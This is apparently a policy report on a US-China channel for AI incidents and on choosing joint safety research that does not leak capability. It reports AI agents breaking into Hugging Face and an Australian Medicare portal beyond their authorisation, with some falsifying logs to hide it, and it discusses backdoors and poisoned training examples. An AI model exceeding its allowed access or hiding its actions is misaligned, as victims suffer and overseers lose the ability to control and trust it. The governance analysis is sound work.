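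If a government regularly ignores hotline calls, the other side learns very little from an unanswered one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten serious incidents is a deliberate attack and that the government responsible ignores 90 per cent of calls after an attack. If it also ignores 60 per cent of calls after accidents, most accidents go unexplained, and an unanswered call raises the chance of an attack only from 10 to about 14 per cent. If it ignores only 5 per cent of calls after accidents, nearly all accidents get an explanation, but an unanswered call raises the chance of an attack to 67 per cent.

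A reliable line is much more useful, then, but its rare failures are more frightening. That is a good reason for the hotline's second circuit and hourly tests, which helped each side avoid mistaking a broken cable for hostility. It also suggests that a government should be able to reply at once, saying only that it has received the message and is investigating. Leaders could authorize an officer in advance to send this reply.

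### What carries over to AI

Routine tests, equipment that reveals no secrets, duty officers and a yearly meeting would all suit an AI channel. It is less clear whether officials at either end would know enough to use it.

| | Warships meeting at sea | A serious AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Can both governments see what happened? | Usually | Often not |
| Who is responsible? | The state whose flag the ship flies | Perhaps a company, a criminal, or nobody yet identified |
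| Who can stop it? | The captain | The developer, if it notices in time |
| How fast does it develop? | Over minutes or hours | Anywhere from seconds to months |

Johnson's remark about the carriers worked because he knew where they were and Kosygin could check. Suppose that the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had instead broken into a Chinese ministry. The White House might have sincerely denied any American involvement, because the facts were in a private company's logs. It would then have had to withdraw the denial, and Chinese officials would have had reason to doubt the next one. An honest first message would say what the government did not know, and the government would need to be able to get answers from American AI laboratories within hours.

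Any channel on which people write to each other can be too slow for an AI incident. If a malicious AI agent copied itself to other computers and doubled the number infected every 20 minutes, the number would grow 512-fold in the three hours that Johnson and Kosygin took to exchange six messages. Governments could talk to explain such an incident and perhaps prevent retaliation, but engineers would have to contain it without waiting for instructions. The 1972 agreement is therefore the better model for fast incidents, because its rules told captains in advance what to do.

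Those rules depended on ships that each side could see and identify, and most AI software cannot be seen or identified in this way. A label identifying an agent's owner would help with honest accidents, as the signal flags did, but an attacker could remove or forge it. The two navies were ready to regulate nearly everything except submarines, which they could not see, so governments will find it at least as hard to write rules of conduct for hidden software. To deal with such software, they will have to rely on the incident channel agreed in September 2026.

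### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

Military drones and uncrewed ships are a more promising subject for rules because they are visible. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American scholars of military technology, have suggested an international autonomous incidents agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would aim to prevent an autonomous craft's unexpected move from starting a fight, partly by making it clearer whether a human intended the move.

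Much of the 1972 text could apply to uncrewed ships with little change. These ships could keep clear of formations, refrain from simulated attacks and show a signal that nobody is aboard. Governments could give several days' notice of tests in busy waters. The 1989 Soviet–American agreement added prearranged radio frequencies for forces that met. A new agreement could require a human officer to answer on such a frequency for every uncrewed vessel, so that a captain who saw a drone ship approaching could ask what it was doing.

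The rules should cover every uncrewed craft, whether a person or a program is steering it. Kahl observed that outsiders can hardly tell the difference, so a rule limited to autonomous systems would lead to repeated arguments over whether it applied. The 1972 agreement avoided a similar argument by regulating what ships did, regardless of what their captains intended.

"Caution and prudence" would be harder to translate into code. A captain can judge what prudence requires, but a programmer has to give the craft a definite rule, such as a minimum distance of 500 metres. A rival that learned this figure could herd a drone ship out of an area without touching it, by repeatedly steering a patrol boat to within 500 metres. Each navy would probably want to keep its exact settings secret and accept a looser public duty to avoid collisions. The other side could then judge compliance only by how the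 craft behaved.

The annual review would become more useful, because a fault in shared software could make every drone in a fleet misbehave in the same way, whereas a reckless captain endangers only one ship. One correction could also repair the whole fleet. But the review would be more demanding too, because the software might change several times between yearly meetings. Technical staff would need to meet more often, or at least exchange notices when an update changed how a drone behaved near foreign vessels.

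There is no sign yet that either government is negotiating such a text. In a Sandia National Laboratories report, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) suggest an official dialogue on the military uses of AI that would build on the Lima statement. They also want more technical experts in the unofficial talks. Either forum would be a sensible place to draft rules for uncrewed craft, provided that naval officers took part, since they did the practical work in 1972.

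An agreement of this kind would easily pass the test of recoverability, because if China ignored the rules, the United States could reprogram its drones and would have lost very little. China would still object to American surveillance near its coast, and might object more if drones made the surveillance cheaper. The two navies could follow Osgood's advice and begin where tension is low, such as off Somalia, where both have patrolled against pirates. They would gain practice with the signals and reviews there, but the rules would not cover the waters around Taiwan and in the South China Sea, where a collision would be most dangerous, until Beijing agreed to extend them.

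## Setting up a channel for AI incidents

### What the two governments have agreed

The two governments announced the AI dialogue and the incident channel at the end of Xi's state visit in September 2026. The White House published the American version in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet on the visit, and Beijing published its own a day later. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Each version says, in about three sentences, that the two countries will exchange views on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in or by November, and set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

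The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology SI, but the Chinese text uses "AI". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying only that it "respects the US side's wording". Neither government's text defines an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that before the summit the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats.

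In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover the testing of advanced models before release and ways of keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each government would use the channel to notify the other swiftly of serious incidents involving its own models, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), which cites the official text. China has not published a matching account.

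The Shenzhen summit nine days later did not fill the gaps. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the channel. Trump told reporters that minimal safeguards would be a good thing. When they asked what those would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

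*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, gives 27 November as the date of the next round and counts the September talks between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng as the first. There is no confirmation yet that officials met on the 27th, and neither government has announced that the channel works. Just before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel, what they would have to report, or what should happen after an alert, so officials still have most of the design to do.

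### Which events trigger a notice

The United States proposed a national security threshold, so that the channel would be used rarely and only for events that might start a conflict. In Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentator says the main unsettled dispute is who decides what threatens national security, because Beijing does not want Washington to define the threshold alone.

Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA he expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Outsiders can check for harm more easily than they can check for a threat. But if a government waits for harm before sending a warning, the warning will come too late to prevent it.

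Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested a trigger based on conduct. Each side would notify the other when an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. An engineer could apply that rule without guessing at the consequences, but it might produce too many notices. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 306 cases of AI systems acting out of control in July 2026, according to Huxiu. If one in ten had qualified, the two sides would have exchanged about one notice a day, and the officers receiving them would soon have read them less carefully.

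Under Bessent's formula, each side reports on its own models. This works when a company runs an agent on its own computers, but it works badly for open-weight models. If a criminal in a third country attacked an American bank with a Chinese open-weight model, Beijing might not know, and Washington might suspect Beijing anyway.

The formula could also leave out mistakes inside a government. Huxiu relays a CNN report that in the spring of 2026 an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off to support a boarding when a senior analyst reread the report and rejected it. The Pentagon would not comment, and a Chinese spokesperson claimed to know nothing about the case. If CNN's sources were right, this error brought the two countries closer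 to an armed clash than any escaped agent has. The commentator suspects that the incident prompted the channel, but the only evidence is that CNN published its report two days before the September talks began.

A workable rule for when to send a notice would probably combine a short list with a catch-all. The list could require a notice whenever an AI agent enters a system in the other country without permission and either alters something or reaches essential services, such as hospitals and power grids. The catch-all would cover anything the other side might reasonably mistake for an attack, including a boarding party sent on a chatbot's advice. Smaller intrusions could go into a monthly summary.

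Theft of a model's weights is harder to classify. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asking whether a stolen model would count as an incident. A warning would help the thief's other potential victims. But the owner would be telling a rival that its security had failed, and the rival might be the thief. Neither government is likely to accept a duty to report such thefts when the channel is first set up.

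### Who must report to each government first

Washington cannot warn Beijing about an incident that an American company has not reported. Triolo therefore argues that both governments first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The existing laws would provide uneven information for the channel. The EU is not a party to the channel, but the table includes it because many American developers sell there.

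| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | California's SB 53, in force since January 2026; no general federal duty for AI developers | National cybersecurity incident reporting measures, in force since November 2025 | AI Act, Article 55, applicable since August 2025 |
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Operators of networks | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
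| To whom | California's Office of Emergency Services | Cyberspace regulators, police or the ministry in charge | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How soon | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | One hour for critical infrastructure, four hours for most other operators | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

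California's deadline is the longest, and its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Most of the criteria require death, injury or a catastrophe. An intrusion that hurts nobody counts only if a model deceived its own developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California may pass reports on to the federal government but does not have to.

China's reporting deadlines are much shorter, but its measures cover damage to networks and data, whatever the cause, and require the operator of the affected network to report it. A Chinese laboratory whose agent broke into an American hospital without harming any network in China might therefore have no clear duty to tell Beijing.

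The European rule is closest to what the channel needs because it covers developers and their models directly. Under the voluntary code, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, a developer should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. An American company could therefore have to report to the EU before it had to report to California, without having to report to the US federal government at all. It is less clear how far the European duty covers a model that the company is still testing before putting it on the market.

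The simplest fix would be for each country to require developers to notify a national desk within 24 hours of finding credible evidence that one of their AI agents had entered someone else's system. A US statute would bind every developer, but Congress might take years to pass one. The White House could get voluntary promises from the leading laboratories within weeks, but a laboratory that expected embarrassment could break its promise. China's regulators could probably issue a rule faster than Congress could pass a statute. In either country, a company that fears punishment has a reason to report late.

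Companies could also warn the foreign victim themselves, as OpenAI eventually did in Australia. This would often be the fastest route because they hold the logs. However, officials in Beijing might not know whether an American company was speaking for its government, and a company facing lawsuits would choose its words carefully. Companies could be allowed to send a victim the details it needs to stop an intrusion, provided they sent the same details to their own government at once.

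### Who staffs the line

The channel grew out of trade diplomacy. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the September discussions within consultations on economic and trade issues, and UDN reports that officials were preparing the next round in the same framework. There is a good case for keeping the channel there, because Bessent and He know each other and can reach their presidents. The framework has also withstood some strain, since the Chinese delegation came to the September talks days after American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation.

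If the channel is grouped with trade talks, a trade dispute could shut it down too. The two countries extended their trade truce by only two months beyond 10 November. If the truce collapsed in January, Beijing might suspend every meeting in that group.

Military command centres have secure equipment and officers on duty at all hours. But China has left military calls unanswered when relations were bad, and a message from the Pentagon could make a company's accident look like an act of war. Technical agencies, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and China's national computer emergency response team, would understand the messages better, but they have less authority to say what their governments intend. Triolo expects the work to require dedicated technical staff.

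A technical desk in each capital, staffed around the clock and reporting to a named senior official, would combine most of these advantages. Bessent and He could be the first two officials, as long as the desks' budget and authority to operate did not depend on the trade talks. Each desk would need staff who read both English and Chinese.

### What a message contains

A first message could say only that something has gone wrong and that the sending government did not order it. Such a message would reveal almost nothing and could go out within minutes, but it would not convince a suspicious reader. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure.

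A denial is more convincing when it comes with information an attacker would want to keep secret. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an intrusion is deliberate (the numbers here are invented). Washington would deny responsibility after 95 per cent of accidents and 90 per cent of attacks, so a bare denial lowers Beijing's estimate only to about 19 per cent. Now suppose Washington also sends the network addresses the AI agents are using and the passwords they have stolen, so that Chinese engineers can shut them out. If Washington would do that after 80 per cent of accidents but only 10 per cent of attacks, the estimate falls to about 3 per cent. The message would have to arrive during the intrusion, because an attacker that had finished would lose little by revealing this information.

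Details of this kind need not reveal how a model works. Chan suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that leave out sensitive details, and the following would be enough for a standard form:

- what happened, where and when, with all times in one agreed time zone;
- whether it is still going on;
- addresses, accounts or other marks by which the victim can recognise the intruder;
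- whether the government ordered or knew of the activity;
- what the sender does not yet know;
- when the next message will come.

The form should not ask for the model's name, its training methods or the test in which it misbehaved, because a victim can block an intruder without these details. A fuller report would help both countries prevent a repeat, but it could wait for the regular dialogue, where each side would have time to remove what it did not want to share.

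### How soon, and how to prove who sent it

The deadline for reporting an incident is most workable if it runs from discovery, meaning the moment when the developer has credible evidence that its agent was involved. A deadline that runs from the incident itself can't be met if nobody has noticed the incident. Waiting until the sender is sure of the facts invites delay, because investigators can always find one more thing to check.

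The desks could send a first notice within an hour of hearing from the developer and a fuller one within a day. Some first notices would be wrong, and a government that withdrew one would lose a little credibility, so each should state how confident the sender is. Chinese operators already work to deadlines of one to four hours at home, which suggests that Beijing would not find this timetable strange.

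The receiver must also be able to verify the notice. AI programs can now imitate an official's voice, and a forged alarm could cause the crisis that the channel is meant to prevent. To check a notice, officers could ring back on a number they already hold. This costs nothing and would be enough for the first few weeks, but it is slow and depends on recognising a voice.

Digital signatures would be safer. The sender's machine attaches a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the receiver checks it against a matching key that an embassy has delivered by hand. This proves who sent the message, though not that its contents are true. The mathematics is public, so neither country would expose its own ciphers. Each message should also have a serial number, so that the receiver can reject an old alarm that an intruder has recorded and sent again.

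The equipment should stay off networks that an agent might reach. VOA notes that the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, and agents able to do that might also be able to delete a warning from an ordinary email system. A dedicated link would be more robust still but would take longer to install, so the two governments could begin with signed messages over the internet and add the link later.

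### When to call the leaders, and what the receiver owes

Most notices should stay with the technical desks. A president who receives every alert will ignore them, and a call between leaders attracts attention, which makes an accident harder to treat as one. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that communication should quickly reach both leaders if an incident affected nuclear command and control or similarly critical infrastructure.

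The two governments could let the senior official judge when an incident warrants a call between leaders, or they could set a written rule. Judgment copes better with unforeseen incidents, but a rule spares a duty officer from having to decide at night whether to wake a minister. The rule could require a call when an incident touches nuclear systems, when people have died, or when either government is considering retaliation. The last condition matters most, because a leader about to retaliate for an accident needs to hear from the other side that it was an accident.

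Neither government has said what it would do with a warning. At the least, the receiver should acknowledge it at once, keep it confidential for an agreed period, and share what its own engineers can see. A stronger duty would be to wait a fixed time, perhaps 12 hours, before retaliating for anything the sender has described as an accident. This would allow time to establish the facts, but neither military would like it, since an attacker could call an attack an accident to delay retaliation. A promise to ask the sender about the incident before retaliating would be easier to accept and would keep much of the benefit.

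The receiver also needs a way to start the exchange. A victim often notices an intrusion before the developer does, and Bessent's formula provides only for notices from the country whose model is at fault. Each side should be able to send evidence of an intrusion, ask whether the intruder is one of the other side's agents, and expect an answer within a day, even if it is only that nobody knows yet.

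### Two incidents from 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, according to the company's technical report. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. In the other case, an OpenAI agent entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

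| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion began | 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI learned that its agents were involved | 20 July | August |
| Delay before discovery | 9 days | 44 to 74 days |
| OpenAI told the Australian government | – | 10 September |
| Delay after discovery | – | 10 to 40 days |

The ranges for Medicare depend on the day in August when OpenAI discovered the intrusion. Australia learned of it after 84 days. If OpenAI had reported it within 24 hours of discovery, Australia would still have waited between 45 and 75 days. No deadline that starts at discovery could have prevented that remaining delay. To shorten it, OpenAI would have needed to monitor its agents more closely while they worked, or to search its old logs sooner.

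Suppose both victims had been Chinese. The Hugging Face attack would have met almost any conduct trigger, but the American desk would have had nothing to send before 20 July. With a right to ask questions, Beijing could have sent its evidence by 16 July at the latest, and the desk could have told every American laboratory what to look for. This might have spared Chinese officials up to four days of knowing about an attack by hundreds of coordinated agents but not who was behind it.

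Whether Washington would have had to report the Medicare case depends on the trigger. The case caused no known physical or economic harm and hardly threatened national security, so neither of those thresholds would have required a report. Triolo's rule would have required a notice. The combined rule suggested above would put the case in the monthly summary, unless the agent had altered something or the two governments counted a health ministry's statistics as an essential service. A Chinese ministry that discovered such an intrusion on its own would probably have thought it deserved more than a line in a summary, which is a reason to treat government systems as essential.

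### Failures to plan for

A government may say nothing about an AI incident because it does not know, cannot decide or would rather not admit it. It has a reason to keep quiet when reporting would harm it more than concealment is likely to. Suppose the blame from reporting would do it 10 units of harm, while concealment would do 40 if discovered but has only a 20 per cent chance of discovery. The expected harm from concealment is 8, so silence looks better. If confidential handling cut the harm from reporting to 5, reporting would look better. These numbers are invented, but by the same reasoning a receiver that publishes every notice will soon receive fewer. The sender should send its warning even if nobody answers, because the receiving desk can still use the addresses in it.

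**False or self-serving alarms.** A state could attack on purpose and blame a runaway agent, or exaggerate an accident at a rival's laboratory to try to make it stop work. A notice should therefore never excuse the sender, who remains responsible for stopping the intrusion and helping the victim. It also should not oblige the receiver to halt any work. Both governments could record which alarms proved accurate and give less weight to alarms from a partner with a bad record.

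Either government could use the channel to gather intelligence. A victim's question shows what its defences can detect, and an answer may show what a laboratory was testing. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasts depends on how well it protects sensitive information. Limiting questions to actual intrusions and requiring evidence would make intelligence gathering harder. A government could still invent an intrusion to see how the other replied, so the desks should tell the victim only what it needs to know.

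Officials in both countries could be blamed for sending incident notices. In Washington, the notices are likely to leak, and members of Congress may ask why the administration is confessing American mistakes to China. In China, a notice that embarrassed the leadership could end the sender's career. Exchanging a few routine notices about minor events early on would make the first serious one less remarkable.

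### Easy to leave, and no limit on development

Either government could leave the channel by no longer answering messages, and its only loss would be the information it had already shared. Joining is therefore reversible as long as the messages leave out sensitive details, but because leaving is so easy, joining is weak evidence of good faith.

Like other confidence-building measures, the channel does not by itself restrain AI development. A laboratory could report a dangerous accident and start a larger training run the next day. The American government wants the channel limited in this way. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

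China has favoured broader arrangements. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reports that a journalist asked the foreign ministry whether it had changed its position by accepting a mechanism that seemed to follow American thinking. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that Beijing was willing to keep talking to Washington, but the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI.

An incident channel could still help lead to restraint. To report incidents, each country would have to learn what its own laboratories' agents were doing, and a government that received several alarming reports might decide to impose limits at home. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that the dialogue next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official,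 is less hopeful, saying the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

Even if he is right, the two governments could do several useful things without another summit. They could exchange the names of duty officers, deliver signature keys through their embassies, and send a test message every day. They could then run a joint exercise on an invented intrusion, with a victim in each country, to measure how long it takes one desk to get an answer from the right engineer in the other country.

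## Choosing joint safety research that does not leak capability

An incident channel carries news of accidents that have already begun. Joint research on AI safety could prevent some of them, and it would give scientists from both countries regular work together. But a technique that makes AI safer may also make it more powerful, so a joint project can leak capability to a rival even if everyone involved is honest, a risk that an incident channel mostly avoids.

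### How safety work can strengthen a rival

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard example of safety research that also advanced capability. People compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the better one in each pair. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Safety researchers helped develop RLHF to get AI systems to do what people want. It also turned programs that continued a text into assistants that follow instructions, which made them much easier to sell. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. Bucknall and colleagues call this kind of side effect a capability externality.

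Safety work can also strengthen a rival without making its models more capable. An air force might keep an AI pilot on the ground because it sometimes attacks the wrong target. If joint research fixed that fault, the pilot would fly no better, but the air force could use it. Some American officials would welcome a Chinese military whose AI made fewer mistakes, while others would prefer that China be unable to trust its AI. A government has to decide which it prefers before it can judge a project on reliability.

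### What benchmark scores can and cannot tell

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely scores on safety tests track general ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most among the models. This gave each model a single capability score, which captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the test scores. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety test, scored so that higher means safer. A correlation of 100 per cent means that the two rankings are identical, and −100 per cent means that one is the reverse of the other.

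| What the test rewards | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising what is right in everyday situations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answering very hard science questions | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Avoiding American social stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
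| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

GPQA appears among the safety tests because researchers use it to study how people could supervise a model that knows more than they do. For comparison, the general tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, so the first four safety tests in the table behave much like further tests of general ability. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half the safety tests they examined behave this way. If the two countries agreed to raise their models' TruthfulQA scores, they could do so by making the models more capable in general.

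These figures show that capable models tend to do well on a test. A government wants to know whether work on a safety problem would make models more capable, and the figures do not measure that leakage directly. Similarly, tall people tend to be better at basketball, but practising basketball does not make them taller. A high correlation is therefore a reason to look more closely at a project, especially at how its scientists intend to measure success.

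A low correlation also does not make a topic safe to share. Making a model forget how to build biological weapons would not advance AI in general, and WMDP scores fall steeply as models become more capable, so the work is needed. But the scientists would have to discuss which facts are dangerous, and neither government wants the other to have those facts.

The models that Ren and colleagues tested are also long out of date, and correlations change as models improve. ANLI, a set of language puzzles that its makers chose because they fooled the best systems of the time, may once have measured something distinct from general capability, but by 2024 its scores had an 81.5 per cent correlation with it. Ren and colleagues recommend repeating the measurement whenever training methods change. A government could do that cheaply for a proposed project, because the calculation needs only test scores.

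### Four risks in four areas

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of safety cooperation between rivals. Cooperation may advance AI everywhere, help the rival more than the country that shares, or expose secrets outside AI, such as a power grid's weak points when the partners study how to defend it. It may also let a dishonest partner do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides will use.

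They then rated each risk in four areas of research where cooperation is under way or has prominent supporters.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
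| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing a training run used. Such a check does not improve the model. The partners can also agree beforehand on what it will reveal, as members of the Open Skies Treaty did when they let each other's aircraft photograph their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. But building a verification method into chips may require detailed knowledge of a rival's hardware, and an inspector who comes to count chips will also see how the owner guards them. A partner might also build a flaw into the verification tools that lets it cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

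Protocols are agreed procedures and definitions. This area has the lowest ratings because protocols mostly write down what both sides already know. A shared definition of an AI incident, which the new channel needs, would be a protocol. So would a standard for protecting model weights, as long as it described the type of protection without revealing whose protection was weak. The main hazard is political, because governments and companies try to shape international standards to suit themselves. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Chinese companies that pushed standards through the International Telecommunication Union and then benefited when China enforced them on foreign firms, though they regard such cases as exceptions.

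Infrastructure covers whatever safety researchers need besides the model. A shared cluster of chips could run large safety experiments, but it could also train a more dangerous model. The partners would at least have a good chance of noticing, since they would all use the same machines. Software for running tests, such as the British government's Inspect, carries far less risk.

Evaluations measure a model without improving it, but the skill needed to find the limits of a model's abilities can also be used to make the model more useful. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. Tests for help with weapons or hacking also draw on secret expertise, unlike tests for false or biased answers. Testing frontier models jointly also raises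 questions of access, which belong in a discussion of sharing test results.

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols better suited to cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations, without ruling out the other two. Their reasoning is persuasive, but the areas are so broad that projects within one area can differ more than the areas themselves do. For example, Inspect and a cluster of several thousand advanced chips both count as infrastructure. Formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a system meets its specification, might reveal properties of a model that its developers didn't know about, so it could leak more than a simple bias test would.

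The ratings are also only judgements. Bucknall and colleagues did not define "minimal" or "moderate", estimate any probabilities, or say how to weigh one risk against another. They left the benefits of each area for later work, so a project could be rated low-risk and still be pointless. None of the 22 authors gave a Chinese affiliation, and Chinese officials might see the risks differently. For example, a count of the advanced chips in a data centre would reveal little about the United States that is not widely known, but it could be much more sensitive for China, because American export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies may buy.

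### Screening a project

A ministry or a laboratory can turn the four risks into a procedure for judging a single proposal.

1. List everything that each side would hand over, including code, data, access to machines and the time of particular people.
2. Ask whether the results would make models more capable or easier to put into use.
3. Ask which country would gain more from them, given what each can already do.
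4. Identify any secrets outside AI that the scientists would need to discuss.
5. Work out what a dishonest partner could do with the access it received.
6. Narrow the project to remove whatever caused concern, then go through steps 2 to 5 again.
7. Proceed only if it would be acceptable for the rival to keep everything it learns.

For a training technique, the second step can include an experiment. Each side applies an early version of the technique to an old open-weight model and compares the model's test results before and after. In an invented example, one technique cuts harmful answers from 20 to 5 per cent and raises the average score on general tests from 60 to 61, while another makes the same cut but raises the score to 68. The second technique leaks capability. The first may also leak it, because a model can become far more useful to customers or soldiers without scoring much higher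 on general tests.

Two projects might both appear on a list of safety topics. In the first, scientists build a tool to prove that a published safety score is genuine. The developer publishes a digital fingerprint of its model's weights, runs the test, and produces a mathematical proof that a model with that fingerprint gave those answers. The proof does not reveal the weights. In the second, scientists use human feedback to train AI agents to stick to their instructions during long tasks.

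| Question | Proving that a score is genuine | Training agents to obey |
|---|---|---|
| What changes hands? | New code, public tests and an old open-weight model | Human ratings, training code and advice on what works |
| More capable or usable models? | No, since the score exists already | Yes, because obedient agents finish more work |
| Who gains more? | Neither side, as far as anyone can tell | Probably whichever side has the weaker agents |
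| Secrets outside AI? | None | Perhaps customers' data, if the tasks are real ones |
| What could a dishonest partner do? | Hide a flaw that lets it fake a score | Slip in examples that teach the agent to misbehave on a cue |
| Can the partners narrow it? | Yes, by publishing the code and paying people to attack it | Only by giving up the training |
| Decision | Go ahead | Leave it to each country's own laboratories |

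The second project may well be more valuable, since agents that ignored their limits caused the worst accidents of 2026. A government that rejects it as a joint project should still want both countries' laboratories to do the work. The partners could still do a small part of it together by collecting descriptions of accidents in which agents exceeded their instructions, leaving out any information about how the agents were trained.

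The first project would need a second screening before anyone used the tool on a frontier model. Producing the proof takes much more computing than running the test, so a developer might want to simplify the proof, which could reveal something about the model or make cheating easier.

### Three nuclear precedents

The sharing of permissive action links in the early 1960s is the most encouraging case. Bucknall and colleagues take it from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). The United States could explain these simple locks without revealing its weapon designs, but few techniques for controlling frontier models are as easy to separate from the model. The case also has the same weakness as the AI pilot, since a government that worries less about unauthorised use may disperse its weapons more widely.

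The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is closer to what Bucknall and colleagues recommend. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but neither superpower had ratified it because they could not agree on how to check each other's explosions. The United States wanted to use CORRTEX, which calculates the size of a blast from how fast the shock wave crushes an electrical cable placed close to the bomb. The Soviet Union preferred to measure tremors. According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), the American cable had to lie within 10 or 15 yards of the explosion, while the Soviet instruments could be many miles away.

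American and Soviet weapons scientists met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. They agreed that both teams would measure two explosions, one at each country's test site. American and Soviet technicians had been working together since April 1988 in Nevada, at one of the most sensitive military sites in the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. They measured an explosion there on 17 August and another at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Central Asia, on 14 September.

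In a statement of 14 September, the United States said the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and non-intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). CORRTEX was its own method, so it was not a neutral judge. But the comparison allowed the two governments to agree on a verification protocol, as they had intended, and the treaty came into force in 1990, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*.

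Improving relations under Mikhail Gorbachev probably made both the experiment and the treaty possible, so the scientists can't take all the credit. The treaty also didn't bring a new cut in testing. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) notes that both countries had observed the treaty's limit since 1977 without ratifying it. The paper credits the renegotiation from 1982 to 1990 with producing new verification procedures and changing attitudes about whether the Soviet Union complied. Scientists in 1988 also knew exactly which quantity to measure. The United States and China have no agreed limit on AI, so joint work on verification would have to start with quantities that a future agreement might limit, such as the computing used in a training run.

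The American exchanges with China's nuclear laboratories ended much worse. In July 1994 Robert Einhorn of the State Department asked the Department of Energy to set up contacts with Chinese scientists, according to *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998) by Prindle, who managed the project at Sandia National Laboratories. The exchanges ran from 1995 to 1998. In 1999 a US House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox alleged that China had stolen American nuclear secrets, and the government cancelled the programme.

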